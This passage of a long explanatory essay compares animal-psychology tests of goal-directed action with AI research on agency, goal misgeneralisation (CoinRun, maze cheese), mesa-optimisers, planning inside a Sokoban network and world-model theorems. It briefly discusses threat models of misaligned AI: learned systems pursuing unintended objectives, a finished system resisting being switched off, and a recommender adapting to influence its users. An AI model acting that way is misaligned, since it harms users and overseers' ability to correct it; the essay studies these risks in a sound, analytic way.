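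However, observers who make the same choices will get the same result. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but observers who use the same frame measure the same speed. Similarly, once the situations and the utility function are fixed, everyone will calculate the same score for the habitual rat, whether that is 0 or 0.69. The difference between the two rats also exists independently of the observer's model, even if calling it "goal-directed" is a choice of words. The rats behave differently after devaluation whether or not anyone attributes a goal to them, and damage to different parts of the striatum can turn one kind of behaviour into the other.

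The answer to the general question of whether a system has goals remains relative. Psychologists rarely ask that question, and instead ask whether a particular action depends on the value of a particular outcome, which an experiment can answer. Alignment theorists can't always narrow the question in advance, because they worry about goals that nobody has thought to test for.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. But they would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for persistence and similar features, without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that today's simulations could become irrelevant if people use AI systems differently in future. Someone also has to choose the situations in a simulation, and if the food pellets in it are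 always good, a system that presses a lever from habit will look the same as one that presses it for the food.

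## Whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

To find out whether a system presses a lever for the food or from habit, an experimenter has to change what pressing the lever does and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

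One of their examples is a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. Another example is a rock that happens to be the best size for blocking a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A score based only on what a system actually does can miss this, because the rock does what something trying to block the pipe would do.

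### A rat and a lever as a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues represent a system as a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a rat with a lever, the graph needs three variables: whether the rat presses, whether a pellet arrives, and how much the rat gains. Pressing affects whether a pellet arrives, and the pellet affects the gain. Pressing also affects the gain directly, because it takes effort. Each of these variables also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes.

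| Variable | Its mechanism variable | Setting at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rat presses | The rat's rule for pressing | Press when the lever is there |
| Whether a pellet arrives | The chance of a pellet with and without a press | 0.8 with, 0 without |
| How much the rat gains | What a pellet is worth and what a press costs | 10 and 1 |

The arrows between mechanism variables show whether the graph contains an agent. If the rat would follow a different rule when pellets were delivered differently, an arrow runs from the delivery of pellets to the rat's rule. The experimenter finds these arrows by changing one mechanism, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the rule changes.

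With these settings, pressing is again worth 7 and doing nothing is worth 0, so a utility-maximising rat presses. The experimenter then delivers pellets with probability 0.8 whether or not the rat presses. Doing nothing is now worth 8, so the rat stops. This intervention, called contingency degradation, reveals an arrow from the delivery of pellets to the rat's rule. Next, the experimenter restores the original arrangement and makes the pellets worthless. Pressing is now worth −1, so the rat stops again. This second intervention, called outcome devaluation, reveals an arrow from the worth of pellets to the rat's rule.

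The experimenter still has to find out what the rat cares about for its own sake. If pellets no longer affected the rat's gain, the rat would have no reason to respond to changes in how they arrived, so the pellets are only a means. The gain has no further effects in this graph, so the rat's response to a change in the pellets' worth can't depend on them. That response does depend on pressing having an effect. If pellets came just as often without a press and pressing took no effort, making them worthless would give the rat no reason to change its rule. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it passes both of these checks. Their procedure labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow as a utility and the one at the end as a decision. Here it identifies an agent that decides whether to press and cares about its gain.

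Adams and Dickinson's control rats had learned to dislike the free food. They provided something close to the second check, because pressing the lever did not affect whether that food came.

The match with the animal tests is less exact in the paper's own example, in which a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right brings cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. These figures swap if the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, or if the mouse slips with probability 0.75. A mouse that is aware of either change will choose left.

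Kenton and colleagues treat the location of the cheese as the mechanism for the mouse's utility. But the cheese is just as tasty on the left, so psychologists would say that both interventions change what the mouse's actions lead to and neither devalues the cheese. An experimenter can devalue the cheese within the formalism, because the mechanism for utility can be set to any rule that turns outcomes into numbers. But someone who followed the example closely could conclude that the mouse is an agent without testing the desire criterion.

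Similarly, if the graph left out the rat's gain, the procedure would label the pellets as the utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the graph includes. Their proof that the procedure finds the correct graph also assumes that agents respond optimally to every intervention, whereas most rats press less after devaluation but don't stop.

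### Adapting with and without relearning

A system can adapt to a change only if it can find out about it. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing the mouse on the ice repeatedly, with the change in force every time, so that it can learn from earlier trials. The experimenter measures the mouse's rule once the learning has settled. Changing only one trial doesn't test the rule, because a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't adjust in time.

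A devaluation test in extinction is much stricter, because the rat may learn something new about the food but may not relearn the action.

Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, the lever could keep delivering unpleasant pellets until the rat's pressing stabilised. A rat that plans would stop at once, and so would one that uses the successor representation. A rat that relies on stored values would stop after enough bad pellets. All three would count as agents, so the procedure can't detect the difference that the extinction test reveals. Only a rat that pressed out of pure repetition, with no other system to override the habit, would keep pressing indefinitely.

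Kenton and colleagues also discuss systems that can't relearn. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the network's weights stay fixed, and its policy generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects. Training it in the altered environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent even though the trained network usually isn't.

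| System | Does it adapt without relearning? | Does it adapt if we include learning, retraining and redesign? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, its designers would build a different one |
| Rat pressing for the pellet | Yes | Yes |
| Rat pressing from habit | No | Usually, because the rat goes on learning |
| Network with fixed weights | Not in general | Yes, training would produce a different policy |

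A rat's learning happens inside the rat, but a network is trained by a separate program that its developers can switch off. It therefore seems odd to count retraining as something the network does, even though it seems natural to count relearning as something the rat does.

A network's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained networks with memory on a version of the two-step task. Each episode lasted 100 trials, and on any trial the rewards or the transitions could swap. The networks' weights changed only between episodes, but their choices within an episode depended on what had happened on the previous trial. We could say that such a network changes its policy, or that it follows one policy that takes its whole history into account. The same two descriptions fit a rat that follows the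 rule "press if you liked the pellets last time you tasted them".

Kenton and colleagues say that we should often include the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This resembles the suggestion that the goal of the tic-tac-toe table lies with the person who made it. Including the creation process makes good sense for systems that developers keep retraining. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system rewarded for the clicks that a model of its users predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change its users' opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the model and therefore the recommendations. The system is then adapting to how it influences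 people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

However, on this broad reading, a rock that a plumber has picked to fit a pipe is also part of an agent. The argument about misspecified goals requires a stricter reading, because it concerns whether a finished system will resist being switched off. We can't infer this from how its developers would have trained it in other circumstances.

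### Habits that agents create for themselves

Long practice on one lever can make a rat's lever-pressing insensitive to its consequences. Something similar can happen to artificial agents as they settle into a routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the cause *policy confounding*. An agent's policy determines where the agent goes, so the policy can create correlations in the agent's experience that would disappear if the agent behaved differently.

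Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal is correct. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. After the first square, the agent sees only its location, although it can remember what it saw earlier. Once it has learned the quickest routes, it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can stop remembering the signal and still choose correctly.

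To test whether agents relied on their location, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. The correct goal was still the one the signal had indicated. An agent that relied on its location would go to the wrong goal, and the performance of agents trained with an algorithm called PPO did fall sharply. The maze had always allowed agents to cross between the paths, so the ice didn't put them anywhere they couldn't have gone before.

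Two other environments produced similar failures. In one, agents collected a key at the start of a corridor and then opened a door at the end. They learned to infer from their position that they had the key, so they failed when they started near the door without it. The other environment required no memory. The agent's observation gave its column and row, but its usual route never used the bottom row, so it learned to ignore which row it was in. It then failed when a diversion sign forced it onto the bottom row.

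The agents became inflexible during training. Their scores in the altered environments first rose along with their scores in the original ones, then fell as the agents committed to one route. PPO learns only from what its current policy does, so its experience narrows as the policy settles. Suau and colleagues compared it with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience. With a store of 100,000 experiences, DQN still performed optimally in both versions of the maze long after it had found the best route, but with a store of 10,000, its performance in the icy maze declined.

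Making DQN choose actions at random 10 per cent of the time corrected the problem even with the small store. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but random actions weren't always enough in the environment with the key. Suau and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs, but they used only small grid worlds and did not establish how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

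This resembles Dickinson's explanation of habits in overtrained rats, since a PPO agent that has settled on one route seldom experiences what happens elsewhere. Varied experience helps in both cases. An agent with older or more random experience continues to track the signal, much as a rat with two actions to choose from stays sensitive to devaluation.

But the agents' failures don't show that they had habits in the psychologists' sense. Nobody made the goals worthless, and the correct goal still gave a reward of +1. The agents went wrong in how they told which goal was correct. A planner that pursued the reward but took its location as evidence of the signal would make the same mistake.

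### A simulation of overtraining

Moskovitz and colleagues came closer to the animal experiments by changing what a simulated lever earned. Their agent consists of two neural networks, a control network that chooses the actions and a default network that learns to imitate it. Noise in the default network's connections keeps it simple. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

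Here L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight of these penalties. As the agent practises an action, the default network learns it, and choosing anything else then incurs a penalty.

In the simulation, pressing gave a reward of 1 half the time, and leisure always gave 0.1. The researchers trained agents for between 100 and 2,000 trials, changed the rewards, and let them learn for another 750 trials. They then measured how likely each agent was to press. The changed arrangements that they call contingency degradation and omission both differ from the usual animal procedures.

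| Arrangement | Average payment for pressing | Average payment for leisure |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Simulated contingency degradation | 0 | 0.1 |
| Simulated omission | 0 | 0.6 |
| Contingency degradation in the usual animal form | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Moskovitz and colleagues report that agents with longer initial training were slower to give up pressing after contingency degradation. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as damage to the lateral striatum makes an overtrained rat more flexible. They had built the agent to explain why brains might have two systems, without fitting it to these results. The default network is also trained only to imitate the control network, not to earn reward, so the simulation supports Miller and colleagues' idea that repetition alone can produce a habit. (Miller worked on both models, and the simulated task came from his earlier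 paper.)

However, in the simulated version of contingency degradation, pressing is no longer rewarded, while leisure is rewarded as before. In the usual animal version, a press brings food as often as ever, so a rat can discover that pressing is pointless only by learning that food also comes when it doesn't press. The simulated agent didn't need to learn this, because the loss of reward was enough to discourage pressing. The result therefore shows that practice can make an unrewarded action slower to disappear, but not that practice makes an agent overlook rewards that would have come anyway.

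The agents also had 750 trials to relearn, so the simulation measures how quickly they adapted, not whether they could adapt without relearning. If Kenton and colleagues' procedure stopped after 750 trials, it might miss an agent that was still adapting.

The effect of training length matches the classic results with rats better than the human results, since Molinero and colleagues found that extra practice made no detectable difference in people. Their test was closer to the animal procedure than the simulation was, because it left pressing as profitable as before but made not pressing even more profitable.

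### The coin at the end of the level

In Suau and colleagues' mazes, the agent creates the misleading correlation itself. Designers can also build one into an environment, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system competently pursues something other than what it was trained to do when it meets new situations. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the system does nothing sensible.

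Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. After training, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

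An agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident, so how often it collects the coin is a poor guide to whether it is trying to. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that collected the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

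A little variety in training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the original failure was replicated, but that in one case an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

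In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Going to the corner is better evidence of a goal than running right in CoinRun, because the mouse had to find its way through mazes with different layouts.

In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so nearly every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It behaved as if keys had become valuable for their own sake. A test of this could be based on Kenton and colleagues' first check. If keys no longer opened chests, an agent that wanted keys only as a means would have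 no reason to respond when someone moved them.

Langosco and colleagues use the comparison between agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation formally. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour is more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. In a small grid test, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so it counted as an agent. A policy that got lost from a new starting point had values of 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which gave it about a 7 per cent chance of being an agent.

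They didn't calculate these scores for CoinRun because the method quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Even if they had, a high score would show only that assuming a goal is a good way to predict where the character runs.

### Habit, wrong goal or false belief?

The CoinRun agent's behaviour has at least three explanations. Running right may be a habit, a response to the sight of a level that was rewarded in training. The agent's goal may be to reach the end of the level. Or its goal may be to get the coin, which it mistakenly expects to find at the end. All three explanations predict that the agent will go to the same place in ordinary levels, but they predict different behaviour after certain changes.

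| Change | Habit of running right | Wants to reach the end | Wants the coin and expects it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level ends on the left | Runs right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| The agent learns that the coin is elsewhere | Runs right | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin |
| The coin becomes worthless | Runs right | Goes to the end | Stops going to the end |
| Reaching the end becomes worthless in itself | Runs right | Stops going to the end | Goes to the end |

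The original experiment comes close to the second test, since the coin is usually in plain sight and the agent goes past the coin anyway. This is evidence against the agent simply having a false belief about where the coin is. But the agent may not recognise a coin away from the wall, in which case it hasn't received the information that the test requires.

Langosco and colleagues' agent has two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's learning. For more evidence, the researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic does contain a false expectation about where reward comes from. If it had predicted a reward for the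 coin, its estimate should have fallen when the agent reached the end and the coin wasn't there.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent following it would have stayed there or come back. The actor reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. This counts against the idea that its goal was to reach the wall, and they conclude that it had learned to move right.

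Moving right could still be either a goal or a habit, because an agent that wanted to be as far right as possible would go through the wall too. An experimenter could distinguish the two by building levels where the agent has to go left before it can get further right. An agent with only a habit of running right would get stuck, while one with the goal would turn back and go round. But turning back wouldn't prove that the agent had the goal, because training on varied levels may have given it a large collection of habits, including one of turning back at obstacles.

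The separation of actor and critic is some evidence that the agent acts from habit. Under Dickinson's definition, an action is goal-directed only if the current value of its outcome helps to control it. The critic is the only part of the agent known to represent value, and after training the actor selects its moves without input from the critic. If someone edited the critic to assign no value to the end of the level, the actor would still run there. However, the actor may contain its own representation of value, which only an examination of the network could reveal.

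Devaluation would be a better test, but it can't be done in the usual way with a CoinRun agent. The agent's network has no memory and its weights are fixed after training, so it can't learn that the end of the level has become worthless. An experimenter could instead place the character near the end of a level and briefly train the agent with a penalty for going further. This would correspond to feeding a rat the pellets away from the lever and making it ill. The experimenter would then fix the weights again and start the character on the left of a new level. If the agent no longer ran right at the start, it might have connected its first moves with the place they lead to.

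The extra training could also make the network worse at moving right in general, just as illness could make a rat sluggish. A control group could solve this problem, as it did for Adams and Dickinson. The control agents would receive the same penalty for moving right somewhere that isn't on the way to the end. If both groups then ran right equally often at the start of a new level, the penalty at the end would have had no specific effect, and habit would be the more likely explanation. If only the agents penalised at the end ran right less often, their behaviour would depend on the value of the end, and the description "wrong goal" would also be justified in the psychologists' sense.

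The answer matters for safety because the two explanations predict different failures. Langosco and colleagues worry that a capable agent with the wrong objective could use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. An agent acting out of habit can also cause damage in an unfamiliar setting, but the habit wouldn't lead it to look for another route when someone blocks its way.

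## Search and goals inside trained networks

The CoinRun agent's behaviour could not show whether the part of its network that chooses moves also represents the value of those moves. Some definitions of goal-directedness depend on internal facts like this, and researchers have begun to examine the internals of trained networks to check them.

### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known definition of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer was an optimiser, because they searched through possible tools for one that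 would hold water in.

A training algorithm is also an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well in training. Most of the networks it produces are not optimisers themselves; an image classifier, for instance, generally just labels images. But training could produce a network that predicts the results of possible plans and picks the plan with the best result. That network would be a *learned optimiser*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser.

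A learned optimiser has an objective that no programmer wrote down. Training favours any objective that produces good performance during training, even if it leads to unintended behaviour later. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where only the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

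Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this internal objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap, just as Shah's twitching robot has a utility function. A system has an internal objective only if it runs a search guided by that objective. By this definition, the minimax tic-tac-toe player is an optimiser, though not a learned one, and the table player is not an optimiser, however well it plays.

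Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action also refers to what is inside the system. It requires representations of what the action causes and of what the outcome is now worth, but neither representation requires a search. A rat that relies on the successor representation seems to have both without searching.

Conversely, a system can search without representing what its actions cause, and so without a belief in Dickinson's sense. A program that looks for the longest word it can make from seven letters is an optimiser with an explicit objective, the length of the word, but it needs no information about what will happen when it prints the word.

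The two definitions also treat value differently. A rat's desire for pellets changes when it is full or has been ill, whereas a learned optimiser's objective may stay fixed once training ends. If the objective is only to obtain pellets, the system will keep seeking them after they become nauseating, and so will fail a devaluation test however well it plans. It will pass if the objective takes nausea into account. So a failure might show only that the experimenter changed something the objective does not cover.

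Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction. They assume that search is enough to produce this behaviour, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a goal-directed system might be organised, clean and messy. In a clean system, the goal sits in a "goal slot", and the engine that pursues it includes the world model, the ability to reason about means and ends, and other abilities. In a messy system, the system appears to pursue a goal because of a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate.

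Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere between general-purpose reasoners and collections of heuristics. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, which suggests a general ability to reason. But they also reach for a biscuit because they happen to pass the jar. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith suggests that varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. The experiments on rats trained with one action or two are consistent with this.

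A devaluation test assumes a small amount of cleanness, because the experimenter changes what the food is worth and expects the rat's knowledge of the lever to stay the same. Rats often pass, which suggests that their brains store the food's value and the knowledge of the lever separately, at least for this action. In a thoroughly messy system, a change in value might also change what the system notices or how well it performs. In Carlsmith's human example, an animal lover takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He would probably do the job worse than an equally able man who enjoyed it, because his compassion would affect how he handled the animals.

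The difference also affects how hard it is to change a network's goal. In a clean system, a small adjustment to the goal slot would redirect all the system's abilities to the new goal, whereas in a messy one, training would have to change many heuristics and habits of attention together. Carlsmith doesn't think messiness makes a system safe, since people are messy and still seek power.

### Minimal agency

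Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the source of goals in a system's history, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Seeing one puts its visual system in a certain state, and because eating is rewarding, learning connects that state to pecking. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the state came to cause it partly through the state's link to red pellets.

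Butlin objects that this account is too broad. The image classifier AlexNet learns to label pictures of pandas because some pattern in its activity correlates with pandas. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't naturally described as an agent and it pursues no goal.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode. AlexNet is trained with the right label for each image, and its answers don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, actions do affect later situations, and training credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it reachable. Butlin proposes that this makes reinforcement learners agents, at least in a minimal sense. His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score.

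DQN is model-free, so a system can be a minimal agent and still fail a devaluation test. A later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), describes a more demanding form of agency, in which systems that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense is closer to this form because it also depends on what the action will cause.

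However, criteria based on a system's history can conflict with criteria based on its mechanism. On Butlin's 2022 account, having a goal requires a certain history of learning or selection. A hand-written minimax program has no such history, so it would seem to have no goal, even though it searches for winning moves and is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### Model-free training, model-based behaviour

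In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) showed why knowing how developers trained a system isn't enough to tell how it chooses. They used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. At each step the network received an observation, its last action and its last reward.

In one experiment, the network repeatedly chose between two options with unknown chances of reward. After training it on many such problems, the researchers fixed its weights and gave it new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. Since the weights could no longer change, this learning must have happened in the network's activity. Model-free training had produced a second learning procedure, which could work quite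 differently from the first. In another task, for example, the second procedure's learning rate was thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 the researchers had used to train the weights.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, describes how such a network behaved in a version of the two-step task. As in the original, option A usually led to situation *a* and option B to situation *b*. One situation gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the situation with the higher chance of reward varied at random between episodes.

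The network's choices fitted the planner's pattern perfectly. Like the planner, it switched to the other option after a rare transition led to a reward. Without information about its rewards, it performed no better than chance.

In the 2018 study, Wang and colleagues also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a planner and a model-free learner, and only the planner's errors explained the network's. They see the network as a model of the brain. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in this way, planning and model-free learning may not be separate systems, because model-free learning creates the planning.

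It is less clear whether the network plans. *Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges Akam and colleagues' finding that an elaborate habit can produce the same pattern of choices. Training gave the network a good chance to learn such a habit, since A usually led to *a* in every episode of a long training run. It could have learned to respond to "*b* is good" with B, without representing where B leads. A devaluation test would help, but the reward reaches this network only as a number among its inputs, and with the weights fixed, nothing in the test can make that number worthless to it. The experiments therefore show that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based, but they don't show what produces that behaviour.

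### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network's activity. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so one push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was trained with a model-free algorithm on 250 million steps of play. It is recurrent and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

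They counted the network as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose moves influenced by those evaluations. Unlike the usual definition of planning, this one doesn't require an explicit world model.

To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes received only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square, but they did far better than probes that received the board itself. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

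The decoded paths changed before the network moved. Several grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, the network seemed to start with an obvious route that was blocked and then replace it with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

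A decoded plan might still be a by-product that has no influence on the moves. Bush and colleagues tested this in levels with a short solution, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity to represent "never" along the short route and a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random probes.

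| Layer altered | Player takes the long path | Same, random probes | Box takes the long route | Same, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Results varied widely between random probes, but the difference was large, especially in the third layer. The ability to use extra thinking time appeared at about the same point in training as the decodable plans.

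This is much stronger evidence of planning than a pattern of choices, because it shows that the network's representation of future moves controls its present move. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests mainly on selected examples. The network's layout matches the grid square by square, which may make planning easier to learn and decode. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a second game and in a different type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

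The network seems to meet most of the belief criterion. It represents where its pushes will take the boxes, uses this representation to choose its moves, and can revise its plans when walls appear or disappear. The desire criterion is untested because the experiments changed the network's route to the targets but never the value of reaching them. For the same reason, it isn't certain that the network is a learned optimiser. It appears to search, but nobody has located the objective of that search.

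### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for the goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze-solving networks. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

When the cheese was not in the top right of the maze, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances in the maze predicted which way it would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the routes diverged. This distance helped predict the route even after they allowed for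 the number of steps to the cheese, as if seeing the cheese nearby attracted the network.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, the highest values appeared where the cheese was. To check whether these channels affect the network's choices, the researchers replaced their contents with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point of divergence changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

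They then set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in one channel, to a high value. Without any retraining, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The rest of its route-finding was apparently intact, so the channel looks like a slot that holds the network's goal.

The researchers could not steer the network to every square, and squares far from the path to the top right were the hardest to reach. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The network's tendency to go to the top right was partly separate from its pursuit of cheese. The researchers computed a pattern of activity that made the network more likely to go to the top right when added, but had no effect when subtracted.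 Subtracting a pattern for the cheese made the network pursue cheese less, but adding it had no effect. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context, and that it represents them redundantly.

It is also doubtful that Mini and colleagues changed a goal in the psychologists' sense. A mouse that goes to the wrong place because it thinks the cheese is there has a false belief, but its desire is unchanged. The altered number seems to act like such a belief, since the channels track the cheese's position rather than its value. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which also changes only what the network registers. To change the value alone, someone would have to find a reversible edit that stopped the network from going to the cheese while it still registered the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues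 did not show that value is stored separately in this network. It may be built into the connections that turn "cheese up there" into "go up", as it would be in a habit.

### Does broad competence require a world model?

These studies each concern one network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve many different long-term goals reliably must have a policy that contains an accurate model of its environment. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's earlier argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

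Researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means an estimate of the probability that situation *s′* comes next when an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, for every *s* and *a*.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that an action's possible outcomes in a given situation always have the same probabilities. The agent must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out Sokoban, where a box can get stuck. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must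 be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that one can extract from the agent's policy, then for *n* greater than 1

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If pressing a lever produces a pellet with probability 0.8, for example, the largest possible errors are as follows.

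| Sub-goals in the longest goals (n) | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that does only half as well as possible must have an accurate model if it performs at that level over long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent may not have learned that the transition can happen.

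### How the proof works

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals as a measurement. Suppose an observer tells an agent to press the lever ten times, returning to it after each press, and to get either more than *r* pellets in total or at most *r*. The agent has to pursue one of these options, and Richens and colleagues construct them so that its action reveals which one it has chosen.

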